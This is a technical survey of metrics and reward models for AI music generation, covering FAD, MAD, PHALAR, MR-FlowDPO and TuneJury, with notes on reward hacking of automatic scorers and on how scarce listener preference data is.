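MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) is a proposed metric that uses features from MERT, a network trained on unlabeled music. MAD clusters the features of real and generated clips, counts how many of each fall into each cluster, and measures how much the two sets of counts differ. Unlike a Fréchet distance, MAD can detect a difference between two sets whose features have the same mean and covariance.

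MAD's average τ on the damage tests was 0.84, but Huang and colleagues used those tests to design it. On MusicPrefs, a fairer test, its τ was 0.62. MAD put 17 of the 21 pairs of generators in the same order as people did, and all four errors involved Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and people ranked fifth. Huang and colleagues call this correlation statistically significant, but they report p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. MAD is promising, but seven generators are too few to establish how reliable it is.

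### Accompaniment that has to fit a song

Sometimes generated music must fit other music, as when a producer needs a drum part for an unfinished song. *PHALAR* (Marincione, Mancusi and colleagues, 2026) tested FAD on this task. The researchers removed the bass or drums from real songs in 98 cases and had three systems generate the missing part. Then 22 listeners gave 880 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the real and generated parts fitted.

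| Source of the part | Listeners | FAD with MERT | FAD with CLAP | PHALAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original recording | 3.86 | – | – | 5.66 |
| Moises | 3.04 | 10.6 | 0.350 | 5.53 |
| STAGE | 2.77 | 12.5 | 0.427 | 3.12 |
| Stable Audio with ControlNet | 2.55 | 10.7 | 0.564 | 3.01 |

Lower is better for FAD, and higher is better in the other columns. With MERT features, FAD ranked the Stable Audio system ahead of STAGE, but listeners ranked STAGE higher. With CLAP features, FAD agreed with the listeners, but probably not because it measured how well the generated parts fit their songs. When Marincione and colleagues gave CLAP a partial song and 64 candidates for the missing part, it picked the right one 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. FAD can't measure fit with any encoder that processes the generated parts alone, because shuffling the drum parts among the songs would leave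 the score unchanged.

PHALAR, their own scorer, compares each part with the rest of the song. Many encoders average their features over time, which discards the timing of individual beats. PHALAR instead applies a Fourier transform, which turns a delay into a rotation that the network can measure. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with individual ratings, compared with 0.28 for the best existing scorer.

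The test is small, and a random ranking of its three systems would be correct one time in six. STAGE and the Stable Audio system differ by only 0.22 points. PHALAR also scored Moises almost as high as the original recordings, although listeners heard a clear difference.

### A worse FAD and happier listeners

MusicRL (Geoffrey Cideron and colleagues, 2024) brought large-scale training on human preferences to music by fine-tuning a music generator on people's choices between pairs of clips. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are hard to collect at scale, and their method builds preference pairs from three automatic scores.

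The text score is the CLAP similarity between clip and prompt. The production score comes from Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human ratings of recordings. The consistency score uses a network that sorts short stretches of music into 1,024 learned categories. This score is high when each stretch clearly belongs to one category, which Ziv and colleagues take as a sign of coherent music.

They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and kept a pair only if one clip beat the other on all three scores. The lead had to be in the top 5% of differences on one score and above the median on the other two. They then trained the generator on 90,000 such pairs with a version of DPO.

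A model could exploit the consistency score by producing silence or noise, which often scored very high, so Ziv and colleagues excluded clips above a maximum score. Training on the text score alone improved the match to the prompt but made the beat less steady. The standard deviation of the estimated tempo within a clip rose from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute. Training on all three scores lowered it to 6.0.

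Listeners compared music from the one-billion-parameter generator before and after training, using 100 prompts and five votes per question. On overall preference, the trained version won 17 percentage points more comparisons than it lost, with a margin of error of 10 points. It led by 43 points on audio quality, and there was no clear difference in how well the music matched the prompt. Yet its FAD had risen from 4.96 to 11.26, which would normally indicate much worse audio.

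The low-quality clips in MusicCaps, the reference collection here, could explain part of the rise in FAD, since cleaner music would be farther from them, but they can't explain all of it. In a related experiment with a smaller generator, FAD against a private collection of high-quality music also rose, from 0.78 to 1.76.

The production score is also an imperfect proxy for human preferences. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) found only a weak correlation between Audiobox Aesthetics and the MusicPrefs votes. A weak scorer can still be useful for training if, as here, the method keeps only pairs with large differences and checks them against other scores.

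### FAD as a training target

Developers already use FAD to choose settings. For an entry in a 2026 music-generation challenge, Kim, Lee and colleagues set the loudness of their clips to the level that gave the lowest FAD (*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, 2026). This carries little risk, because changing the loudness offers few ways to lower FAD without improving the music. Using FAD to choose between generators is riskier. A developer who picked the version with the lowest FAD would have rejected the one that Ziv and colleagues' listeners preferred.

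Training a generator directly on FAD, as FD-loss does with Fréchet distances for images, would put the metric under much more optimization pressure. The image results can't predict the outcome, because audio encoders have different blind spots and people may notice different flaws in sound. A useful experiment would need to evaluate the music with human listeners and an encoder not used in training. It should also test whether the music follows the prompt, which FAD doesn't measure.

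### TuneJury: one score from four sets of votes

FAD can't determine which of two clips is better, so best-of-N selection and most reinforcement learning need a reward model. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an open reward model built from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, from Grötschla and colleagues | 15,600 | crowdworkers |
| SongEval | 2,986 | professional musicians |
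| MusicPrefs | 2,515 | crowdworkers |
| Music Arena | 699 | users of a public voting site |

About 17,500 of these pairs went into training, and they record different kinds of judgment. The 15,600 AIME pairs are all the comparisons in that survey, and in half of them people chose the clip that better fitted a description rather than the one they preferred. MusicPrefs voters never saw the prompts. SongEval's musicians rated songs individually, and Kim and colleagues then paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.5 points.

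TuneJury feeds CLAP features for the prompt and the clip, plus MERT features for the clip, to a small network that produces one score. Only this network, which has 2.8 million parameters, learns from the votes, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Training takes minutes on one GPU.

TuneJury is 70.9% accurate on 2,035 held-out pairs, ranging from 67% on AIME to 91% on SongEval, where the filter had removed close comparisons. Its accuracy was 46%, about the same as guessing, when its scores for a pair differed by less than 0.13, and 97% when they differed by more than 2.64.

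#### Human votes and machine-made labels

The closest earlier model is CMI-RM, which can also take lyrics and a reference recording as input. It learned from about 110,000 labels made by a language model and about 6,600 pairs labeled by people. The next table compares both with Audiobox Aesthetics and SongEval-RM, which learned directly from the musicians' ratings. The PAM and MusicEval columns show rank correlations with ratings of musicality, and the other columns show pairwise accuracy.

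| Scorer | PAM | MusicEval | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuneJury | 0.61 | 0.67 | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| CMI-RM | 0.66 | 0.83 (familiar) | 78.2% (familiar) | 73.4% |
| SongEval-RM | 0.70 | 0.69 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.62 | 71.6% | 67.4% |

"Familiar" marks tests whose source also supplied training data for the scorer. On the other two tests, CMI-RM slightly leads TuneJury, and its 1.5-point lead on Music Arena is close to the sampling error. Without the machine-made labels, CMI-RM's correlation on MusicEval was only 0.50, so those labels made up for much of the shortage of votes.

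SongEval-RM, which was trained on ratings, matched or beat TuneJury on all four tests. This is some evidence against Kim and colleagues' case for pairwise comparisons, which is that ratings are unreliable because people use scales differently. Ratings from trained musicians may suffer less from this problem.

A newer music encoder also helped. Trained without the Music Arena votes, TuneJury reached 76.8% on CMI-Pref with the newer encoder and 73.8% with the original encoders.

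Disagreement between listeners limits all these scores. Two of the researchers judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One matched the recorded vote on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%), and they agreed with each other on 26 (87%). Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of the highest achievable score, but TuneJury's 71.9% may be near it.

#### New generators

TuneJury's training votes end in January 2026. Its agreement with people dropped to about 54% on Music Arena votes from February and March, and was about 64% on votes from April. Kim and colleagues think noisy votes explain part of the drop.

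Anchor calibration corrects TuneJury's scores for each new generator by adding a constant. If TuneJury scores everything from one generator 0.5 too low, adding 0.5 corrects comparisons between that generator's clips and clips from others. About 100 new votes were enough to recover around five percentage points. But the constant cancels when both clips come from the same generator, so anchor calibration can fix a leaderboard but can't improve best-of-N selection or the within-group comparisons used in reinforcement learning.

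### Three uses of TuneJury

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to select clips, optimize a generator's starting noise and fine-tune a generator. They measured the results with automatic scores and reported no listening test for any of the three uses.

#### Selecting the best clip

Four generators produced up to 32 clips per prompt, and TuneJury picked the one it scored highest. That score can't fall as the number of clips grows, so its rise is little evidence that the music improved. CLAP similarity to the prompt also improved for all four generators.

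Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) gave conflicting results depending on the encoder. When TuneJury chose from four clips instead of one, both versions of MusicGen scored better on FAD with CLAP features and worse with MERT features. AudioLDM 2 scored worse with CLAP and better with MERT. A researcher who reported only one encoder could have concluded either that choosing from more clips helped or that it hurt.

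#### Optimizing the starting noise

The second use resembles ReNO for images. Kim and colleagues used eight denoising steps per clip and adjusted the starting noise five times.

| Generator | TuneJury score | MAD | Match to prompt | Clips with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

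MAD measures the distance between generated music and 706 real tracks, so lower is better. TangoFlux improved on every measure. Stable Audio got a higher TuneJury score, but its output became less similar to the real tracks and matched the prompt slightly less well.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting points. TangoFlux makes sounds of all kinds, and its music started with a very low score. Many changes that raise such a low score probably fix faults that any measure would detect, so the measures improve together. Stable Audio's clips had fewer obvious faults, so the changes that still raised their score were more likely to suit TuneJury's particular encoders and training votes. Some of these changes made the clips less like real music.

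The size of the gains fits this explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, TangoFlux's gain means that 83% of people should prefer the new clip, compared with only 56% for Stable Audio. Even if TuneJury were perfectly accurate, listeners would show little preference for the new Stable Audio clip.

After optimization, TangoFlux also scored higher on TuneJury than the unoptimized Stable Audio, though its MAD was still almost twice as high. The MAD values are hard to compare because the two evaluations used different numbers of prompts, but a higher TuneJury score alongside a worse MAD is a reason to doubt the TuneJury score.

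The evidence of harm to Stable Audio is thin, because it rests on 30 prompts and the match to the prompt fell by only 0.007. Ziv and colleagues' results also show that people can prefer music that has moved away from a reference collection. Listeners would have to compare the clips to settle whether Stable Audio got worse.

#### Fine-tuning on the best clips

For the third use, Kim and colleagues generated 900 clips with a small model called FluxAudio-S, then fine-tuned it on the 90 with the highest scores, a method called expert iteration. At the highest of three learning rates, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but MAD worsened from 1.76 to 2.43. Half that rate gave most of the gain, with a score of 0.11, and MAD worsened less, to 2.04.

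Repeating the process at the lowest rate made the results worse, and by the third round the TuneJury score had fallen below its starting value. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the same trade-off between reward and realism, but reward hacking should raise the reward. The drop looks more like the result of training repeatedly on a few dozen of the generator's own clips.

The conflict between TuneJury and MAD has also been cited as evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference. It does suggest that TuneJury's scores aren't random, but a scorer that simply rewarded loud music could conflict with MAD in the same way. Only listeners can confirm that TuneJury measures human preference.

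### Selection and preference tuning in a challenge entry

Five of TuneJury's eight authors used it for their entry in the Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge at ICME 2026, a multimedia conference. Kim and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter generator with each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input. When generating music, they set this input to 5.0, although no training clip had scored above 2.76.

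The next table shows the effect of each step on 100 test prompts. FAD uses CLAP features here.

| Version | FAD | Match to prompt | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| released generator | 0.600 | 0.230 | −0.39 |
| trained with scores as input | 0.468 | 0.262 | 0.03 |
| fine-tuned on its best clips | 0.432 | 0.290 | 0.52 |
| score input moved | 0.427 | 0.283 | 0.54 |
| preference tuning | 0.424 | 0.285 | 0.53 |

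Fine-tuning on the best clips was the only step after the initial training that clearly improved the score and the match to the prompt. The generator made about 630 clips, and the team kept the best 64, ranked with equal weight on TuneJury and CLAP similarity. They mixed these into the original training set of 535,000 clips, then trained briefly on the 64 alone. The drop in FAD from the first row to the second is larger, but those generators were trained differently, so the score input may not be the cause.

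Preference tuning lowered FAD by only 0.003, while changing the final system's random seed raised it by 0.013. This is weak evidence about tuning on human preferences, because the 2,000 preference pairs came from CLAP's ranking of how well each clip matched its prompt. The earlier selection step had already used that measure, so there may have been little left to gain.

The team also found a clear case of reward hacking. TuneJury's scores partly tracked whether a recording had vocals, so the generator began adding voice-like sounds to instrumental music when trained on scores of full recordings. Its FAD against an instrumental reference was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for an otherwise identical generator trained on scores of the instruments alone.

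Scoring the instruments alone reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the team still ran every finished clip through vocal-removal software three times.

### How few votes there are on sound

TuneJury's 17,500 training pairs are a small fraction of the million or more used to train the largest image reward models. One reason is the time it takes to listen. Playing both clips in all 15,600 AIME comparisons takes about 87 hours, and full songs would take far longer.

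Existing votes are also hard to combine. Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, reviewed 150 papers on music generation from one conference series and extracted 284 questions that researchers had asked listeners. Only five papers had working links to their questionnaires. A dataset that pools such studies may therefore mix votes on melody, sound quality and personal taste without recording what each vote was about.

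The supply of preference data is uneven across media. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assembled 317,000 preference pairs to train a reward model for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Only 12,000 of the pairs concern generated video, and none concern generated audio.

Their benchmark shows a similar imbalance. A judge reads a written criterion, compares two outputs and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Six general models that accept audio averaged 70.5% on text but only 34.8% on generated sound, which is about chance with three possible answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. All the audio pairs came from a single generator, which probably made the two outputs in each pair harder to tell apart.

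Preferences about other media can partly substitute for preferences about audio. Jin and colleagues built their reward model from a general model that scored 21.9% on generated sound. Training on preferences about text, images and video raised the score to 64.0%, and training on text preferences alone raised it to 56.0%.

Part of that jump comes from how the test treats ties. The trained model gives each clip a numerical score, and Jin and colleagues count two clips as tied when their scores differ by less than a cutoff, which they choose to maximize accuracy. The original model had to declare ties itself and did worse than guessing, so it may have handled ties badly. The improvement still suggests that some of what a reward model learns from one medium carries over to another.
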